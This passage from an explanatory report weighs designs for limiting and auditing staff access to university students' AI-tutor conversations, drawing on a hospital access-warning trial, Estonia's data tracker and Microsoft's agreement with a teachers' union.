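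"Leave personal matters out of the summary" is an instruction of the same kind. A summariser may follow it most of the time but still occasionally mention something like a student's divorce. The quantum tutor's designers avoided this weakness by not giving the analytics assistant any transcripts. Where a university can't do that, it should assume that any summary could contain anything from the conversation, and restrict access accordingly.

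### Expiry dates

All these designs become safer if the records are kept only for a limited time. Susnjak and colleagues ask for limited retention but do not say how long. Ruta held 23 conversations in a month, a rate that would produce about 1,100 over a four-year doctorate. If the system deleted each one after 30 days, her supervisor could never search more than about a month's worth, and a search for "duplicate" two years from now would find nothing about the eleven children.

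The amber dot that flags a conversation should expire no later than the transcript, as should the session summaries and any spreadsheets staff have exported. If the transcript disappeared after 30 days but the dot stayed, Ruta would have a mark against her and no way to disprove it. Exports are the hardest to control because a copy in a supervisor's email won't expire automatically.

Deletion also destroys evidence that would help a student. The Canvas logs helped clear the students at Dartmouth, and Ruta's log would show that she found her data error herself. A student could keep her own copy if she downloaded it in time. A university could also suspend deletion when a student disputes a decision. If staff could also suspend it, they should have to name the student and the dispute. Otherwise, they could keep everybody's records indefinitely because of a general worry about cheating.

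### Keeping the records away from the grader

Under separate custody, the people who hold the records are not the people who judge the student. ChatGPT Edu allows this because a workspace owner in a central office can withhold access from every lecturer, as Duke does. A professor who buys a ChatGPT Business plan for his doctoral students becomes the administrator of their accounts, so the same person holds the records and judges the students.

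Susnjak and colleagues recommend role-based access, which gives permission to a job rather than a person. This stops a lecturer from opening the records of students in other courses. It works less well in a small department, where one person may hold several jobs. Ruta's supervisor might become director of graduate studies next year and gain access to the records of everyone in the programme, including hers. A better rule would also bar anyone who grades, funds or writes references for a student from opening that student's conversations or approving a request to do so.

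A custodian could also release only part of a log. If an examiner suspected that the AI had written Ruta's third chapter, the custodian could search the log for evidence and pass on only the relevant exchange. The examiner wouldn't see Ruta's question about people who leave. The custodian would still have read it, but would be a stranger with no say in her career. Some students would prefer that, like the Korean interviewee who would rather share an account with strangers than with close friends.

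The custodian still works for the university, and a dean can put pressure on a records office more easily than on an outsider. Requiring approval from a second office, ideally one that represents students, would make this harder. It would also slow access, which is an advantage except in an emergency. No trial seems to have compared separate custody with ordinary access to AI conversations.

### Emergency access

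Hardly anyone would object if staff opened a conversation in which a student had described plans to kill herself. But it is hard to write an exception to the access limits that covers this case and little else.

Susnjak and colleagues start with a response that needs no human reader. When a student brings up a wellbeing problem, the assistant passes it to a university-approved screening model, which encourages her to reflect and directs her to people who can help. The model does not counsel or diagnose, and any escalation follows rules she has consented to. Even so, they rate the risk of new harm from using AI for students' mental health as high. The main advantage is speed, because a student writing at 11:40 at night would see a phone number immediately, while a member of staff might not read her message until morning.

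If staff do need to step in, the rule for when they can read a student's conversations matters most. The instructor who wanted to inspect at-risk students was using a dashboard that counted relying too much on direct answers as a risk. If staff could open transcripts because of flags like this, the exception would soon become routine. At a university of 10,000 students, a flag that wrongly marked 5% of them each month would lead staff to open the conversations of about 500 students for no good reason.

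An exception would apply only when someone's life or safety was in immediate danger. A trained welfare officer, not the supervisor, would read the conversation that raised the alarm and tell the student afterwards that somebody had read it. The supervisor might learn that the student needed an extension, but not why. Nobody could use what the officer had read for grading or discipline. A record of who had opened the conversation would help show whether staff kept to these rules.

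Even with a narrow exception, the officer will have to interpret ambiguous messages. A student who writes "I can't go on with this" may be thinking of suicide or may be struggling with her methods chapter. Phoning her would usually clarify what she meant sooner than reading her other 22 conversations, and it would give her the chance to explain.

### Choosing between the designs

The right design depends largely on how many students the report covers. A lecturer with 300 students can learn most of what she needs from totals, and the minimum group size and the noise take away almost nothing useful. In Ruta's department of nine, the graduate office can learn almost nothing from a total that is safe to show. The best source on a student's progress there is the student, through what she forwards and says in meetings.

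Classes of 20 or 30 are the hardest case because they are too small for detailed totals, too large for a long weekly conversation with every student, and usually taught by the person who grades the work. Named summaries are most tempting in these classes. A university that allows them could at least leave out question counts, show each summary to the student first, and delete it at the end of the term.

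| Design | What staff can see | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release by the student (Susnjak and colleagues) | What she forwards; totals with consent | None from use | Supervisors can press students to send more; logs may survive deletion |
| Totals only (Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides) | Patterns across the class | One course with five students and no comparison group | Easy to guess who is who in a small class |
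| Minimum group size and noise | Approximate figures for larger groups | In commercial use; no published trial with student AI conversations | Useless for small departments |
| Summaries without transcripts (MRDash) | Names, session counts, summaries and risk marks | One workshop with 14 people | Teachers cannot check the summaries, and can still rank students |
| Expiry dates | Recent records only | No trial | Copies escape deletion; evidence that helps students is lost |
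| Separate custody | Only what the custodian releases | No trial | The custodian works for the university |
| Emergency access | One transcript, to a welfare officer | No trial | A loose trigger makes it routine |

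## How can the people who look be audited?

Ruta's university has a detailed record of what she did but no record of who read it. If her supervisor looked six times in one evening at the summary that mentions her doubts, nobody else would know. An access log would record who viewed which student's data. Limiting what a dashboard shows leaves staff less to misuse, but they can still misuse what they can see.

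### What an access record contains

Suppose Ruta's supervisor wants to read the conversations behind "concept support high". In a well-designed system, he first gives a reason, such as "preparing for Thursday's meeting". The software then stores his name, the time, the reason and every item he opens, and sends Ruta the same details. Later, someone outside her chain of supervision reviews the entries for unusual patterns, such as a lecturer opening the logs of students he does not teach, or a supervisor reading a year of conversations the night before a progress review.

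Small choices determine whether such a record is useful. Each viewer needs a personal account, because an entry under a login that five people share identifies nobody. The software should record searches, since a search for "duplicate" reveals more about a viewer's purpose than opening a file does. It should also record exports, because rereading a downloaded copy creates no new entries. If the university emailed the monthly summary to Ruta's supervisor, the log would not show whether he had read it. To record that, the university would have to keep the summary on the dashboard and send him only a link.

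An access record is also a way of monitoring staff, so a German university would probably need its staff council's agreement to introduce one. Some tutors might look less often if they had to explain why, and so miss a student who needed help. But monitoring seems to work best on single, well-defined acts, like the cancelled sales that the restaurant software searched for, and opening a named student's file is such an act.

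### How chained fingerprints expose a deletion

The person with something to hide may also control the record. For example, a professor who administers his group's workspace might be able to delete an entry about himself. Chained fingerprints make such a deletion detectable. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a piece of text. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint.

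In a simplified version, each entry's number is the time, written as a whole number, plus the conversation number. To get the entry's fingerprint, the system multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry's number, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Entry's number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05, supervisor opens conversation 4 | 1405 + 4 = 1409 | 7 × 0 + 1409 = 1409 | 409 |
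| 23:40, supervisor opens conversation 21 | 2340 + 21 = 2361 | 7 × 409 + 2361 = 5224 | 224 |
| 09:15 next day, graduate director opens conversation 9 | 915 + 9 = 924 | 7 × 224 + 924 = 2492 | 492 |

Suppose the supervisor deletes the 23:40 entry, which shows that he read Ruta's question about leaving. The graduate director's entry now comes straight after the 14:05 one, so its fingerprint should be the last three digits of 7 × 409 + 924 = 3787, which are 787, but the log still contains 492. Anyone who repeats the calculation can tell that somebody has changed the log.

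This rule is easy to get around. If the supervisor changed 23:40 to 13:40, the fingerprint would still be 224, and his late-night visit would appear to have taken place during office hours. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 64 characters from the entire entry, including the name and the reason. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

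Even a strong function does not stop someone who controls the whole log. He could delete the entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, and the chain would look intact. He could also remove the newest entry, since nothing after it depends on it. The university therefore has to send the latest fingerprint to people whose copies he cannot alter, for example by printing it at the bottom of each message to students. If Ruta's message from March showed 492 and the log now gave 787 for the same entry, she would have evidence of tampering.

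The chain proves only that nobody altered an entry after the software wrote it. It cannot detect a screenshot, a colleague reading over the supervisor's shoulder, or a technician who copies the database without going through the dashboard. The reason recorded in an entry may also be false, so somebody still has to check it, for example by asking whether there was a meeting on Thursday.

### Warning emails in a hospital

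Hospital staff can often open the records of neighbours, colleagues and relatives, so hospitals are a good place to test whether monitoring people who view records works. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied a large academic medical centre that used software to monitor access to patient records. Between January and July 2018, the software flagged 444 medical staff who had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they were not treating.

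That night, 219 of them received an email telling them that the hospital had identified them and that such access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received nothing. By the end of July, 4 of the 219 warned employees (2%) had done it again, compared with 90 of the other 225 (40%). The unwarned group committed 326 further violations, 313 of them involving the same patient as before. A supervisor preoccupied with one student would likewise keep returning to the same record.

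The trial has weaknesses. The researchers call it nonrandomised, yet their methods section describes the warned employees as "randomly selected" without explaining how. The same section mentions an unrelated statistical test of hospitals' Medicaid costs. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. Even so, modest differences between the groups could not explain a gap of 38 percentage points.

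The software also logged the staff who received no email, and 40% of them carried on. A university should therefore expect little from an access log if it never contacts anyone about what the log records. The trial had no unmonitored group, so it cannot show how many people the log itself deterred. The warned staff may also have feared punishment, although the hospital disciplined nobody until after the trial.

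The hospital could write a simple rule because a doctor who is not treating a patient normally has no reason to open that patient's record. The same rule would catch a lecturer reading the log of a student in another department, but not Ruta's supervisor, who always has a plausible connection to her. An audit of his access has to rely on the reason he gives for looking, instead of a list like the hospital's list of treating staff.

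### Estonia's data tracker

Since 2017, Estonian residents have been able to log in to the state portal and see which agencies have looked at their data. According to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, each agency connects its own database in a common format so the portal can display all the entries in one place. Agencies also get an application that lets their internal auditors check staff queries.

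In Plantera's *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, Maarja Kirss of the Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate describes the tracker as a preventive tool as well as a source of facts. If a doctor opens a neighbour's medical record out of curiosity, the neighbour can see this in the tracker and complain to the Inspectorate. Penalties are typically no more than €100. In 2020 a police officer was fined €48 for using a police database for private research, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Police Officer*. Plantera attributes the deterrent effect to officials knowing that the system logs them, not to the size of the fine.

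That explanation is plausible, and the hospital trial supports it, but the Estonian evidence is weaker. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that Liisa Pakosta, the minister responsible, credits the tracker with helping to identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. Neither she nor Kirss gave figures for misuse before and after residents could see the entries.

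The tracker has also produced entries that residents could not explain. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* describes people who might find that a doctor had accessed their data even though they had no recent appointment. The cause was software that automatically requested more data than it needed. Canvas refreshed itself on the phones of Dartmouth students, and students would have similar trouble if they received a message every time a dashboard did this. An access record for AI conversations should separate visits by people from requests by software, and keep both.

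Connecting a database to the tracker is still voluntary, and only 22 are connected, so an empty page does not prove that nobody looked at a person's data. In November 2026 the government approved a bill that would extend the tracker to about 300 databases, including ones that the police and the Internal Security Service use. According to the bill's explanatory memorandum, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (Regiina Sepp, Aas, Jakobson and colleagues, 2026), the Information System Authority would be responsible for checking that agencies connect, and an agency that claims an exception would have to justify it.

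Residents under surveillance would learn of it only after the proceedings had ended. A university could handle misconduct inquiries the same way. The software would make the log entry immediately but notify Ruta only when the inquiry closed.

Estonia's enforcement register gives investigators automated access to information about bank accounts. The ministry had allowed this on condition that account holders could see the queries from 1 October 2026. The tax authority and the bailiffs met the deadline, but the police and the Internal Security Service did not, and the ministry had their access closed (Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register*, 2026). The head of the security service asked for its access back, arguing that the law does not require the tool that shows people these queries for security work (Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to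 enforcement register*, 2026). A university could impose the same condition on vendors and withhold student data from any dashboard that cannot record access.

### Microsoft's agreement with the teachers' union

American schools have the beginnings of an outside check on AI companies. On 7 September 2026 Microsoft signed an agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher training centre run by the American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union. Randi Weingarten, the union's president, told Education Week (2026) that anything short of legally enforceable provisions was "simply a wish list".

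ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a legally binding agreement with third-party audits that applies to all schools with Microsoft contracts from 1 November. According to its text, though, the agreement took effect on signature and gave Microsoft 90 days, until 6 December, to make the protections available to school districts that ask for them. Fortune (2026) notes that a district can enforce the protections only once they are in its own contract. The agreement runs for two years, and Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice.

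The audits in the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) are mainly certifications, in which an outside firm checks a company's security and privacy management against a published standard. Microsoft already holds most of them and aims to get the one for managing AI systems by the end of 2027. A certifier might find that Microsoft controls its engineers' access properly, but would have no reason to ask why a head teacher opened a pupil's conversation.

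Microsoft's staff may open student data, including prompts and metadata, only as far as their job requires, and Microsoft must log each time they do. A technical annex also requires Microsoft to log "all access" with the time, the user and the action, to keep the logs for at least 180 days, and to prevent ordinary users from changing them. On a plain reading, "all access" covers access by teachers and administrators. The Academy can query the logs, and a district that adopts the terms presumably could too, but no clause lets a pupil or parent see who has opened a conversation.

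The agreement places no new duties on schools. They own the data, can export it at any time and decide how long to keep it. The Academy promises to teach educators not to use AI for automatic disciplinary decisions, emotional assessment of pupils or surveillance that predicts behaviour, but a district that did these things would not be breaking its contract. If Ruta's university were a customer on these terms, it could demand a log of every Microsoft engineer who had seen her conversations without telling her whether her supervisor had seen them.

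One clause could still protect students from their schools. If Microsoft's product saves information about a user to remember them later, including summaries of conversations, Microsoft may use it only to serve that user, who must be able to view and erase it. So a summary that the assistant kept for its own memory could not feed a dashboard. The clause might not cover a summary that the software wrote for a teacher in the first place, and it would not cover products that schools use but Microsoft does not design mainly for education.

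The 180-day minimum is short for a doctorate. If Ruta's supervisor read her conversations in her second year, the record of it could be gone before he decided whether to let her submit. Access records can reasonably last much longer than transcripts, because they contain little about the student. A university could delete the conversations after 30 days and keep the record of who opened them until a year after the degree, provided it identified conversations by number and not by title.

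### Contract audits in New York City and Los Angeles

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, have stopped students from using AI for a year, in elementary and middle schools in New York and through high school in Los Angeles. The Associated Press reports that both also plan wide-ranging audits of their AI tools and their contracts with technology vendors, mainly to check privacy, openness and accountability.

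A contract audit can establish what a vendor may do with students' data and whether a school has agreed to terms it overlooked. Because it examines documents, it will not reveal whether a teacher has read students' conversations out of curiosity. But the auditors could ask, for each tool, which school employees can open a student's conversation and whether the tool records it when they do. The pause is a good time to ask, because districts can settle these questions before another year of conversations accumulates, an advantage that universities with years of logs no longer have.

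Josh Golin, who directs Fairplay, a nonprofit concerned with children's safety online, fears that high-profile privacy standards will lead schools to use a product because the company has a good record on data. Similarly, a university could treat its access records as permission to collect more data.

### Whether telling students is enough

Universities usually tell students about data collection in a notice at enrolment. In *Towards More Transparency in Learning Analytics*, Stoo Sepp (2025) randomly assigned three kinds of notice from a fictional university to 187 students at a regional Australian university. One was vague, one listed in detail what data the university collected, and one gave the same details as icons, like a nutrition label.

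Students then rated how sure they were that the university collected each of 18 kinds of data, from 1 (sure that it did not) to 5 (sure that it did). The average was 3.34 with the vague notice, 4.05 with the detailed text and 3.91 with the icons. Detail made students more aware, and whether it came as text or icons made no reliable difference. The detailed notices did not make students more accepting of data collection or significantly change their views on who should have access.

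This result is useful to a university that hopes a clear notice will win students over. It may also suggest that the notices were honest, since information should not have to persuade anyone. But the students each read one notice from an invented university and answered immediately, and the notices left out who could see the data. Students might react much more strongly if they learned that a particular person had read a particular conversation.

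Sepp's students were more willing to give access to their instructor (between 3.26 and 3.46 on a four-point scale) than to the staff who mark their work (between 2.52 and 2.85). In a doctorate one person often fills both roles, so a notice that only says "your supervisor" doesn't separate the two, though students treat them differently.

Notifying students each time someone opens their logs could also make the chilling effect worse. Ruta might ask fewer questions after reading that her supervisor had opened conversation 21 at 23:40. But she would be reacting to a real visit instead of guessing, and in a month with no messages she would know that he had not looked.

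### Who appoints the auditor

A supervisor's own department is a poor choice of auditor, because colleagues have reason to accept his explanations. An internal review can also fail without any obvious bad faith. In Estonia, a police officer checking a gun licence obtained an ambulance crew's notes about a patient, and the force's own review missed it, according to Teige (2026), in *Watchdog Warns Police Over Patient Records*. On 20 November the Data Protection Inspectorate formally warned the police. Officers must now establish what they need, which law allows the request, and whether a narrower question would do.

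An auditor's funding matters as well as its formal independence. Companies normally choose and pay the firms that certify them. The Academy, which can enforce the agreement against Microsoft, is part of a $23 million programme that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic fund. The agreement has a better arrangement for a separate study of how fairly AI products treat different groups of students. Microsoft pays for the study, but the Academy or an independent academic institution selects the researchers, and Microsoft may not influence or delay publication. A university could copy this by paying for an auditor whom the student union or another university selects.

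The auditor would rarely need to read a conversation, since the access record contains the viewer, the time and the reason. Reviewing a random sample of entries would keep the work manageable. Suppose the auditor asks for an explanation of 5% of them. A supervisor who has opened conversations 20 times without good reason would face at least one question with a probability of:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

For someone who has done so three times, the figure is only 14%. Sampling therefore catches habitual visits, while the messages to students are more likely to reveal a single one.

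### After a finding

The hospital's experience suggests starting gently. A same-day email stopped nearly all the repeat visits there, and sending one would cost a university almost nothing. A supervisor who ignored the email could lose access.

Shutting off everyone's access is a blunter response, and it can harm the people the data was meant to help. In 2025, after a review by the office of the Chancellor of Justice, Pakosta suspended the right of Estonia's Money Laundering Data Bureau to request bank information through the enforcement register. Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026) reports that the suspension was still in force more than a year later. The bureau's head said that if someone moved stolen Finnish money to an Estonian account, his staff could not tell Finland where it had gone. Since then the National Audit Office has begun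 examining the bureau's queries to state databases, including whether anyone can check them afterwards (Daily Baltic's *National Audit Office begins audit of FIU data requests*, 2026). It expects to report in the third quarter of 2027.

Punishing the viewer does not reverse decisions he influenced using what he learned. If Ruta's supervisor had read her question about leaving and then advised the committee against extending her funding, a reprimand would leave the decision in place. The university would have to make the decision again, with advice from someone who had not seen the conversation or heard about it from the supervisor.

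### Complaining without harm

An Estonian patient who complains that a doctor looked at their records out of curiosity can find another doctor, but if Ruta complains, the man she accuses will still approve her chapters and write her references. Her department has nine doctoral students, so removing her name from the complaint would hardly hide who made it.

It would help if students could ask a question before accusing anyone. Kirss reports that the Estonian Inspectorate receives over 3,000 inquiries a year, and that questions now outnumber complaints. People often just want to know whether something is allowed. Ruta could ask the auditor whether a visit at 23:40 was normal, then decide whether to complain.

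The auditor could also hide complaints among routine checks. If every supervisor had to explain two randomly chosen entries each term, the auditor could replace one with an entry that a student had queried. A supervisor asked about Ruta's conversation could not tell whether Ruta had raised it. This works only if the routine checks take place every term, since a supervisor who had never faced one would guess the reason.

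The disguise fails once Ruta needs a remedy that he will notice, such as a new adviser for the funding decision. The auditor could request the change by citing only the access record, without saying whether a student had complained, but he might still suspect her. If his next reference for her was lukewarm, an auditor would struggle to show why, and in Britain she would have no right to read it.
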